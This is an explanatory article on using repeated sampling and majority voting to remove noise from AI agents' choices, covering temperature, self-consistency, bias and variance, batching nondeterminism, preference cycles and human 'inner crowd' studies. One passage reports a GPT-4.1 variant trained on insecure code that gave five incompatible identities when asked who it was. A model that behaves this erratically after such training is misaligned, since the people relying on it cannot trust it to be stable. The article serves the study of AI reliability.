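# Repeated sampling and majority voting as a way to remove noise from AI agents' choices

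## What does it mean to average away an agent's noise?

Repeated sampling means running an AI model several times on the same question, and majority voting means keeping the most common answer. Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent ten times on one message about a refund. Six runs look up the order, two pass the case to a human, and two ask the customer for more detail. The customer, the order and the message were the same each time, so the differences came from the agent. A majority vote would choose the look-up, and if each vote used enough runs, nearly every repeat of the vote would give the same result. This is harder to do with a person, who remembers their earlier answer and can't be reset to the state they were in before giving it.

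The differences between such runs are output noise, and each run, with its answer, is a sample. The source of the noise determines whether a vote removes it and, if so, what remains.

### How a model samples, and what an agent adds

The refund case adapts a toy calculation from a tutorial in which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, trace an agent's variability to its sources. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

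$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. The token is added to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely token. A sampling decoder uses a pseudo-random number to pick among tokens according to their probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five.

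T is the temperature. In the toy case the agent has four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and the temperature changes their probabilities like this:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely option and higher ones spread it more evenly, but the ranking of the four options never changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists common settings of 0.7 for factual tasks, 1.0 to 1.2 for creative writing, and zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, for code and mathematics.

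An agent is a model run in a loop. In each round, a program combines the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a list of tools into one text. The model continues the text, and the program reads an action from the continuation, carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next round. One unlikely token early on can therefore change the tool call, its result and the steps that follow. Runs can also differ because databases and web pages change, and because the way a server groups requests can slightly shift the model's token scores before sampling. Fixing the random seed controls only the sampling, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so rerunning an agent from exactly the same state also requires freezing its environment.

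*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measures the resulting spread by both the share of runs that give the most common answer and the number of distinct action sequences. An agent can be more consistent in its answers than in its actions. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which reran tool-using agents on 50 compliance cases, an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet repeated its decision on 41 cases but its sequence of tools on only 22. A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated both on all 50, though this consistency is not evidence that its decisions were right.

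### Bias and variance

Statisticians split error into bias and variance. Suppose the correct refund is 100 dollars and an agent, run five times, proposes 106, 108, 110, 112 and 114. The average answer is 110, and its error of 10 is the agent's bias. The variance is the average squared distance of the runs from 110, which is 8. The average squared distance from the correct refund is 108, which is the bias squared plus the variance.

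Suppose a second agent proposes 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Its average is exactly right, so its bias is zero, and its variance is 200. On a single run it is worse than the first agent, with an expected squared error of 200 against 108. But it is better when many runs of each are averaged, because its error shrinks towards zero while the first agent's falls only towards 100.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is about 7% for the tidy agent and 100% for the scattered one. Earlier statisticians usually studied how much a model's predictions would change if they trained it again. Hägele and colleagues instead hold one trained model fixed and measure how its outputs vary between runs, which is the quantity that matters for voting.

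Answers to many questions can't be averaged, so the modal answer, the one a model gives most often, takes the place of the average. The model is biased if its modal answer is wrong, and it has variance if some runs give a different answer. A majority vote converges on the modal answer as the number of samples grows, whether or not that answer is correct.

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) shows both noise that voting can remove and consistent errors that it can't fix. The study asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, was right all ten times on 72.9% of them, wrong all ten times on 13.9%, and gave mixed answers on the remaining 13.2%. Voting could help only in the mixed cases, and in some of those the wrong answer would win. Based on the paper's breakdown,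 a majority vote over the ten answers could have been right on at most about 82% of the hypotheses, compared with about 80% for a single run. Much of the remaining error seems to come from a tendency to answer "true", since the model was right only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the original studies had failed to support.

### Self-consistency

The usual way to vote over a language model's answers is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The procedure has three steps.

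1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought").
2. Sample several such chains independently, with the temperature above zero so that they differ.
3. Discard the reasoning and return the final answer that the largest number of chains reached.

With more than two possible answers, the winner may have less than half the votes. This is strictly a plurality, but it is usually called a "majority vote". The method needs no further training and no second model to check the work. It assumes that correct lines of reasoning should reach the same answer, even if they differ, while faulty ones should reach different answers. The assumption fails where faulty reasoning tends to lead to the same wrong answer.

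Setting the temperature to zero removes the variation in a model's answers without averaging them, so the result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose a model can start a problem in three ways. One has probability 0.4 and leads to the answer 12, and the other two have probability 0.3 each and both lead to 15. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely start and answers 12. Sampling gives 15 on 60% of runs, so a vote over many runs returns 15. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) state formally in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that a vote estimates the probability of an answer summed over all the reasoning that leads to it, which can't be read off a single chain. They add that plain counting works best when answers are short and discrete. Two programs can do the same job with different code, and exact matching would count them as different answers.

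The original gains were large. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model went from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain of reasoning, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%). Without that adjustment, the weighted vote reached only 59.9%. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found a much smaller gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 98% of a set of competition problems with one sample and 99.6% with fifteen, using a second model to choose among the answers. The gain was small because few errors of any kind remained on that test, so it is weak evidence about problems that current models still often get wrong.

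### Two meanings of "incoherent"

Writers on AI use "incoherent" for two different failings. An agent may be called incoherent because its answers vary between runs, a sense that includes error-incoherence, or because its preferences are not transitive. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The simplest violation is a preference cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

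Noise and cyclic preferences can occur separately. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A on every run has a cycle but no variance. Another agent might pick A over B in 70% of runs, B over C in 70%, and A over C in 80%. Its choices vary considerably, but its majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. If its choices are independent, a single pass through the three pairs will still produce a cycle by chance 17% of the time, and voting removes this kind of cycle.

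Distinguishing these senses also resolves some apparent disagreements. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute over whether models become more or less coherent as they become more capable. They cite Hägele and colleagues, who found that the random share of error grows with model size in some settings, and Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models' choices between pairs of options fit a single scale of value more closely. These findings could both be true of the same model, since the first is about errors on tasks with a known answer and the second is about the pattern of preferences.

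Variation between runs need not be a fault. Graham and colleagues say that the question may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently across runs, or the model may be indifferent between the options but forced to choose. They wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations and sampled each model 20 times on each question. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic held on average the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code was far less consistent. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 gave one. A vote among those 20 samples would select one identity, but it is doubtful that this would be what the model "really" took itself to be. Averaging away noise assumes that the model has a stable answer, and it may not have one if it is indifferent or has a split identity.

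Cyclic preferences can cost a person money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with the example of a new professor who has cyclic preferences over three contracts. He pays a dean 20 dollars for each swap to a contract he likes better, and after three swaps he is 60 dollars poorer and has the contract he started with. Philosophers call this a money pump and treat it as evidence that cyclic preferences are irrational.

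Gustafsson grants that in the simple version, an agent that foresees the whole sequence can stop trading in time, so he changes the offers. The agent now starts with A and knows that it can either pay a little to keep A and end the matter, or wait for an offer of B and, after that, an offer of C. It foresees that it would choose C over A at the end, and would therefore choose B over C before that. Its real choice now is between B and A minus a small payment, and it pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

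### The argument

Psychologists have argued that inconsistent choice can be a sensible response to noise inside the brain, because a way of weighing options known as selective integration can earn more under such noise even though it sometimes produces cycles. If noise is the excuse, an agent able to vote its noise away would seem to have lost the excuse. Set out in steps, with the questions that test each one, the argument runs:

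1. *Noise makes brains choose inconsistently.* This depends on why a noisy brain might do best by choosing that way.
2. *Digital agents can be copied and rerun from the same state.* For a question with a written answer this is easy. In a long task each action changes the situation, so the test is whether an agent can vote on actions as well as answers.
3. *Voting removes noise.* It matters here how much of an agent's error is random to begin with, how many votes it takes and what they cost, and what happens when the samples share a mistake.
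4. *So digital agents need not choose inconsistently.* This could fail even if everything before it were true, because a vote over one agent's own varying preferences can create a cycle. Testing the step means finding out how that happens, whether people and language models show such cycles when asked repeatedly, and which ways of combining samples avoid them. Only then is it possible to judge whether cheap voting removes the case for inconsistent choice.

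The argument also switches between the two meanings of incoherence. Voting removes variation between runs, but the conclusion also rules out cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If an agent makes the same cyclic choices on every run, voting won't remove the cycle.

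## Why might a noisy brain do best by choosing inconsistently?

Someone choosing between two holidays may compare the weather, then the cost, then the culture, adding each comparison to an overall impression. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue that people give too little weight to whichever option is worse on the attribute they are considering, and that this protects their decisions from noise in the brain. This process, called selective integration, can produce preference cycles, which the researchers regard as a side effect.

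### The model

In the model, each option has an accumulator, which is a running total of the evidence in its favour. The person considers one attribute per step, and the total for option A changes like this:

$$Y_A(t) = (1-\lambda)\,Y_A(t-1) + g_A(t)\,X_A(t) + \xi\,\zeta_A(t)$$

$$X_A(t) = s_A(t) + \sigma\,\rho_A(t)$$

Here s is A's true value on the attribute, and X is the value as the person perceives it. The gap between them is early noise, whose size is σ. The person compares X for the two options. The better one counts in full, so its gain g is 1, while the worse one has a gain of 1 − w. The gating parameter w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 both values count in full, and at w = 1 the worse value counts for nothing. (One of the paper's equations prints the reduced gain as w, but its text and worked examples use 1 − w.)

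Late noise, of size ξ, enters when the person adds the gated value to the total. The symbols ρ and ζ stand for fresh random draws at every step. The leak λ makes the total lose a fixed share at each step, so recent attributes count for more. Option B follows the same equations. After the last attribute, the person picks the option with the larger total.

Early noise passes through the gate and can change which option counts as worse. Late noise is added after the gate, so changing w alters the size of the evidence but not the late noise.

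### How equal options form a cycle

Take three holidays whose scores are the same three numbers in rotated order, with higher scores better on every attribute:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Expense | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Culture | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Without noise or leak, option A scores higher than B on weather and expense, so it loses credit only on culture and ends with 45 − 10w. Option B loses credit on weather and expense and ends with 45 − 25w, so A leads by 15w. The same calculation puts B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each by 15w. Any w above zero therefore produces a cycle among options of equal worth. This holds for any three different positive scores rotated in this way, because the lead always equals w times the middle score.

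Noise makes the cycle probabilistic. With w at 0.5 and late noise of 10 per step, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A about 62% of the time each. That breaks weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, then A should beat C at least half the time. Averaging away the noise without changing w would make the same cycle appear on every pass.

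### What people did

Tsetsos and colleagues tested the prediction with bars on a screen. In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars, with a new pair every 400 milliseconds, and tried to pick the stream with the higher average. The bars represented the scores of two job candidates, and accurate participants could earn a bonus. On some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People usually chose that stream, picking stream A over B 61% of the time, B over C 63% of the time, and C over A 62% of the time. The preference was statistically significant in 17 of the 28 participants individually.

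Counting wins doesn't fully explain people's choices, because they were also sensitive to the averages. When the experimenters made every bar in one stream slightly taller, people chose that stream more often, even if it still lost most of the pairs. They also favoured variable streams. Suppose one option scores 20 and 10 and the other scores 15 twice. Each wins once, so counting gives a tie, while full gating gives the variable option 20 points and the steady one 15. In the experiment, accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the better stream was the more variable one than when it was the steadier one.

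Lack of time or information doesn't seem to explain the effect either. The preference for frequent winners was similar in a second experiment, which slowed the bars to one pair per second. In a third, it was stronger with sequences of twelve pairs than with six.

The first experiment showed each pair of streams only once, so it was unsuitable for testing weak stochastic transitivity in individuals. In the fourth experiment, 21 people compared the same three candidates on intelligence, motivation and experience, usually 162 times per pair. Eleven of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. One of the eleven had a cycle in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts, apparently because large differences swayed that person more than frequent small ones.

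Only three of the 21 failed a stricter test, the triangle inequality. It checks whether the choices could have come from a person whose ranking changed from trial to trial but was always transitive. One participant chose A over B 66% of the time, B over C 63%, and C over A 64%. Shifting rankings could produce those figures, but not the 80%, 81% and 82% of another participant.

In reply, Tsetsos and colleagues say that the stricter test misses real cycles of moderate size, and that shifting rankings are implausible in such a controlled task. The one obvious source of shifts was the random order of the attributes, because people gave more weight to whichever came last. They simulated people with this habit but no gating. Even for the two participants whose fitted settings were most likely to mislead, false violations appeared in only 3.2% and 0.15% of 2,000 simulated sessions. The simulations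 address the effect of order, but not every reason a ranking might shift. There is also a wider dispute over whether human cycles are real at all.

### When discarding information pays

A simulation tested whether gating helps when choosing between a better option, with values averaging 100, and a worse one, with values averaging 95. Each decision took twelve steps, and both options' values varied from step to step with a standard deviation of 10. The simulation covered values of w from 0 to 1 at five levels of late noise, with a million decisions for each combination. Without late noise, w = 0 was best. The best value of w rose as late noise increased.

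The model's equations show why. For the same two options, they give roughly these rates of correct choice:

| | No late noise | Late noise of 15 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting (w = 0) | 89% | 75% |
| Selective integration (w = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |

Under equal weighting, the better option finishes 60 points ahead on average. Variation in the values gives that lead a standard deviation of 49, and late noise adds variation with a standard deviation of 73, which is larger than the lead. With w at 0.5, each step won adds about 50 points to an option's lead, and the better option finishes about 207 ahead. The standard deviation from the values grows proportionally more, to about 193, so gating does slightly worse than equal weighting when there is no late noise. But late noise still has a standard deviation of only 73, so it matters much less against the larger lead.

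Noise favours selective integration only when it enters late. Early noise has the opposite effect. As it increases, the option that wins on a single attribute is less often the better one overall, and the best w falls back towards zero.

The authors concede that a large enough gain on both inputs might do better than selective integration. In the case above it does, since multiplying both inputs by four and weighting them equally gives about 87% correct at the same level of late noise, with no cycles. They set this option aside because organisms have limited energy and computing capacity. Selective integration is therefore "optimal", as their title has it, only if the brain can neither reduce its late noise nor amplify its inputs enough to outweigh it. The cycles themselves bring no benefit, and appear when options happen to be arranged in unusual ways, such as the rotation above.

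### Do people gate because they are noisy?

If gating is a defence against late noise, people with more late noise should gate more. Tsetsos and colleagues estimated late noise and gating for each participant and found that they rose together in all four experiments, with correlations of 0.63, 0.80, 0.52 and 0.81. Estimating two parameters from the same choices can create a false correlation, so they repeated the procedure on simulated people whose noise and gating were unrelated. The correlation was 0.03, which makes an artefact unlikely. These results don't establish that noise caused the gating, because the experiments compared different people and didn't raise anyone's late noise to see whether they gated more.

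A later experiment came closer to doing that. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average tilt of eight striped patches. Fainter patches were harder to see, which added noise early, and more varied tilts were harder to combine, which added noise later. Each change cut accuracy by about 12%. On half the trials, people also had a cue that was right 75% of the time. A sensible observer would rely on it more whenever the patches became harder to judge. People did so when the patches were faint, but when the tilts were varied, they used the cue less than in the easy condition and were overconfident about their answers.

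People who don't notice their late noise are unlikely to be adjusting w to it as they go along. Evolution or long experience could still have set a fixed level of gating that suits a noisy brain, so the result is mainly evidence against flexible adjustment. Moran and Summerfield worked on both this study and the 2016 paper.

The selective integration model has had mixed results. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* (Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang, 2022) reanalysed five datasets from 144 people choosing between gambles. A third gamble, which people could see but not choose, shifted their choices between the other two, and the model reproduced this pattern. This supports the model as a description of how people compare options, but not the claim about why they compare them that way.

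*Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) found much less support. In the study, 112 people saw two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and judged which had the higher average. The numbers in each sequence stayed the same across conditions, and only the pairing changed. People were right 74% of the time when numbers of similar size appeared together, and 52% to 53% of the time otherwise. Anyone who added up each sequence separately would have done equally well in every condition, so people do seem to compare options pair by pair, as selective integration assumes.

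Yet selective integration was not the best-fitting model for any participant. A rule that raises each difference to some power before adding it up best described over half of them. If the power is below one, small differences get disproportionate weight, which produces the same cycle as gating. In the holiday example, A beats B by 5 points twice and loses by 10 once. With a power of one half, the two wins are worth 4.5 together and the loss 3.2, so the rule favours A. For another 30% to 40% of people, the best model had noise that grew with the difference between the paired numbers. This noise causes errors without favouring either option, so it produces no lasting cycle. Models that combined the two mechanisms fit best overall.

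People may handle digits differently from bars. Still, the mathematical result, that gating helps against constant late noise when inputs can't be amplified, is better supported than the claim that human brains gate for this reason.

### Can a brain average its noise away?

The case for gating assumes that the brain can't remove late noise. Brains do reduce some noise by averaging. Many neurons respond to the same input, and later stages can pool their signals. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the variance of the average over n neurons is 1/n of the variance in one. Pooling can't remove noise that the neurons share or noise that enters afterward, and the late noise in the model is best understood as whatever noise remains.

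Brains also pool evidence over time. *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions* reports that monkeys and humans choose based on the total evidence they have seen, not the single strongest piece, and that rats also combine early and late evidence. This helps against late noise because the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. With late noise of 15 and no leak, accuracy with equal weighting would rise from 75% after twelve steps to about 91% after forty-eight. But real totals do leak, and in all four bar experiments people gave more weight to what they had seen last. A longer look can add less when early evidence fades more.

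A person can also make the whole judgement twice and average the results. Vul and Pashler reported in 2008 that this works. They asked eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either at once or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment after registering their plan in advance. The error in this table is the average squared distance from the right answer:

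| Study | Second guess | People | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% |

The replication again found that averaging two guesses reduced error, but it did not clearly reproduce the extra benefit of waiting between them. Compared with the first guess, averaging reduced error by 50 points after a three-week delay and by 48 points with no delay. Compared with the second guess, averaging did help more after the delay, but the original data had shown a clear benefit of delay only in the comparison with the first guess.

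Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed a much larger dataset of 1.2 million guesses from visitors to a Dutch casino chain, who estimated how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. Averaging a person's guesses improved accuracy, but even the average of unlimited guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as the average of two people's guesses. With the effects of learning removed, it would be equivalent to averaging the guesses of only about one and a half people. This is because averaging one's own guesses reduces only random noise, and the variance of people's personal biases was about twice the variance of that noise.

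Waiting did help here. A person's guesses had a correlation of more than 0.8 when made at the same moment and about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. With the longer wait, the gain from averaging the first two guesses rose from 16–18% to about 30%. Visitors chose when to guess again, so part of that difference could reflect who came back and when.

Yes-or-no judgements show the same modest gain. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people decided three times whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They were right 81.8% of the time on the first pass, and pooling each person's three answers raised this to 84.0%. Pooling the answers of three different people gave 88.5%. People got only 65.5% of the pairs right on all three passes, so there was plenty of noise to remove. In a second experiment, leaving a week between passes brought no clear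 improvement.

These repeats were not independent samples of a fixed way of judging. Within a single session, people became steadily more inclined to answer "same", so their bias was different by the third pass through the photographs. The drift was smaller, but still present, when the repeats were a week apart. People may also remember an answer they have just given and stick to it, or deliberately move away from it, as Vul and Pashler's instructions required. Waiting lets the memory fade, but it also gives people time to change in other ways.

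A model restarted from a saved state avoids both the drift and the memory, but it begins each time with exactly the same biases. A forgetful person partly avoids this problem, because someone who returns to a question weeks later may approach it from a new angle and make a different mistake.

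## How much of an AI agent's error is random?

A vote can remove only the random part of an agent's error, so the size of that part limits how much voting can help. Runs of the same agent differ for several reasons, and repetition doesn't average out all of the differences.

### Where the variation comes from

Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation by the layer of the system at which they enter. Four matter most for voting:

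| Source | What differs | Does a vote over repeated runs average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The tokens the decoder draws | Yes |
| Batching on the server | Rounding in the token scores | Yes, if the runs go through different batches |
| Prompt wording and examples | Phrasing, format, choice of examples | No, if every run uses the same prompt |
| Environment | Web pages, files, time limits, service failures | Only where the change affects some runs and not others |

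Batching is a less obvious source of randomness. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant figures, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The software chooses an order of addition that is fast for the current batch, so other people's requests can alter the last digits of a token's score. If the two leading tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher.

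In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that a model's output varies at temperature zero because the batch of requests processed together varies, and that an identical batch gives an identical result every time. He rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel computations finishing in an unpredictable order. He asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With new low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally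 took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a token. They ran a small model on the same texts alone and then in batches of 32, and the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes were among the 4% of steps where the top two scores were closest. When they reran the texts alone, nothing changed, which supports He's explanation. Rare changes add up over a long answer, and on school arithmetic problems, about 54% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Training the model to separate its top two scores cut this to 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

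Wording seems to matter less on simple questions. Graham and colleagues asked 20 short factual questions in three wordings each (for example, neutral, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat) and sampled each wording 20 times. On at least 17 of the 20 questions, every leading model took the same position in all 60 answers. Where models varied appreciably, their answers varied several times more within one wording than between wordings.

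The environment can matter more. Infrastructure settings alone can shift scores on agentic coding tests by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software* that environments also change over time in tests that depend on outside software. If an update to that software makes every run fail, the failure is a bias and voting can't fix it.

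### Why temperature zero doesn't remove noise

At temperature zero, a model doesn't sample tokens, so its output on a short question is nearly repeatable, but long outputs vary more. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, compared with 1.7 points for a model of similar size that didn't reason at length. In one case, two answers diverged where the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed the variation in accuracy on this test, though small differences remained on others.

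Agents vary even more visibly, because a changed token can change an action. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice at temperature zero. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two runs of one agent typically first differed at the 5th token, and setting the temperature to zero delayed this to the 56th, but the agent's overall score varied as much as before.

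In one task, an agent had to change how a program handles pages of results. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

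Even if an agent gave the same answer every time, the noise wouldn't necessarily have been averaged away. Temperature zero follows a single path, which may not end in the most common answer. In the earlier example, it gave 12 and a vote gave 15. Even the most likely complete text may give a minority answer, because a more common answer can be spread over many different texts. Following one path can also lower a model's score. DeepSWE-preview, a model with extra training on coding tasks, solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at zero, with the same surrounding program. Devstral 2, a larger coding model, solved 63.5% at its usual temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within the noise.

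An agent that always gives the same output for the same prompt is still sensitive to how the prompt is worded. If two tokens are nearly tied, a small change in wording may lead it to pick the other one and make a different choice. Anyone who reran only the original prompt would see the same mistake each time and call it bias, although it might be due to an arbitrary detail of the wording.

### How many failures are inconsistent?

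Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on every problem, which makes it possible to separate consistent failures from occasional ones. These figures are for five attempts, with each model at its recommended temperature:

| Result of five attempts | DeepSWE-preview | Devstral 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Some succeed and some fail | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| All fail | 47.1% | 23.8% |

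A single run of DeepSWE-preview fails on 65.6% of problems, and all five runs fail on 47.1%, so only about 28% of its failures are on problems it solves at least once in five attempts. For Devstral 2 the share is about 35%. The share is similar for a very different task. In the study of business hypotheses by Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, roughly 30% of GPT-5 mini's errors were on hypotheses that it sometimes got right.

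These shares don't directly measure how much voting would help. An agent that solves a problem once in five attempts usually fails, so voting would tend to make failure more likely. More attempts would also turn some of the "all fail" problems into mixed ones.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Each program's score was the chance that it would rank a late flight above one that left on time. Scores typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across identical runs, more than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the spread came from differences in what the agents wrote or from changes in the hosted models. The task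 has no single correct program to measure error against, so these results show how much scores vary but not what share of the agents' error is random.

### Measuring the random share

Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how much of AI models' error is random. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025 and weaker than today's leading systems. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about AI safety, and the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and knowledge questions, they varied the worked examples in the prompt, taking three samples with each of ten sets. The variance they measured therefore includes the effect of changing the prompt, which voting over samples from one fixed prompt would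 not remove.

For multiple-choice questions they split the error like this:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities that one sample gives to the options, and CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty for giving the correct option a low probability. f̄ is the "average" sample, found by multiplying the samples' probabilities for each option, taking the appropriate root and rescaling the results to add up to one. D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error.

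Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and, in the coding tasks, with the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore split the samples for each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. Even so, long reasoning may not be the cause of the noise, since a model may reason for longer on runs where it has already become confused. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

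Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions, but the same or higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones. Accuracy improved with size at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions bias shrank faster than variance. Gemma 3, another family of open models, showed the same pattern on the knowledge questions. In Llama 3, error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest questions.

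The result was similar in an artificial task, where larger models lost bias faster than variance as they learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the lowest point of a curve. This result is weaker evidence about voting, because the researchers ran these models at temperature zero from 4,096 starting points. The variance was between starting points, and repeating a run from any one of them would not have averaged it away.

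### What a high score means

Graham and colleagues argue that error-incoherence can be high for a model that hardly varies. In the format used for the open models, each sample is a single letter, which the calculation treats as near-certainty in that option. Averaging such samples by multiplication puts almost all the weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost vanishes and nearly all the error counts as variance. Whenever one answer is clearly the most common, the result is close to

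$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}$$

where p_m is the share of samples that give the most common answer and p_g is the share that give the correct one. They illustrate this with invented votes from nine samples on a question with three options. The last column adds what a much larger vote would return if the answers kept these proportions:

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence | A much larger vote |
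|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | Right |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | Wrong |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | Any of the three |

In each of the first two rows, the model departs from its usual answer once in nine samples, but its error-incoherence is eight times higher in the first row, where that answer is right. The score is therefore a misleading measure of how erratic a model is. It is a better measure of how much error a vote could remove, since voting would fix all the error in the first row and none in the second. The last row is an exception because the model is guessing. A vote would still be wrong two times in three, even though 94% of the error counts as variance.

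Error-incoherence, the share of errors that are random, can rise as models improve. Suppose a small model answers 100 questions. It always gets 40 wrong, is right 70% of the time on another 20, and always gets the rest right. It averages 46 errors per run, of which six, or 13%, are random. A larger model always gets four wrong and is right 80% of the time on another 20. It averages eight errors, of which four, or 50%, are random. The larger model varies less, and voting would correct fewer of its answers, but its error-incoherence is almost four times as high.

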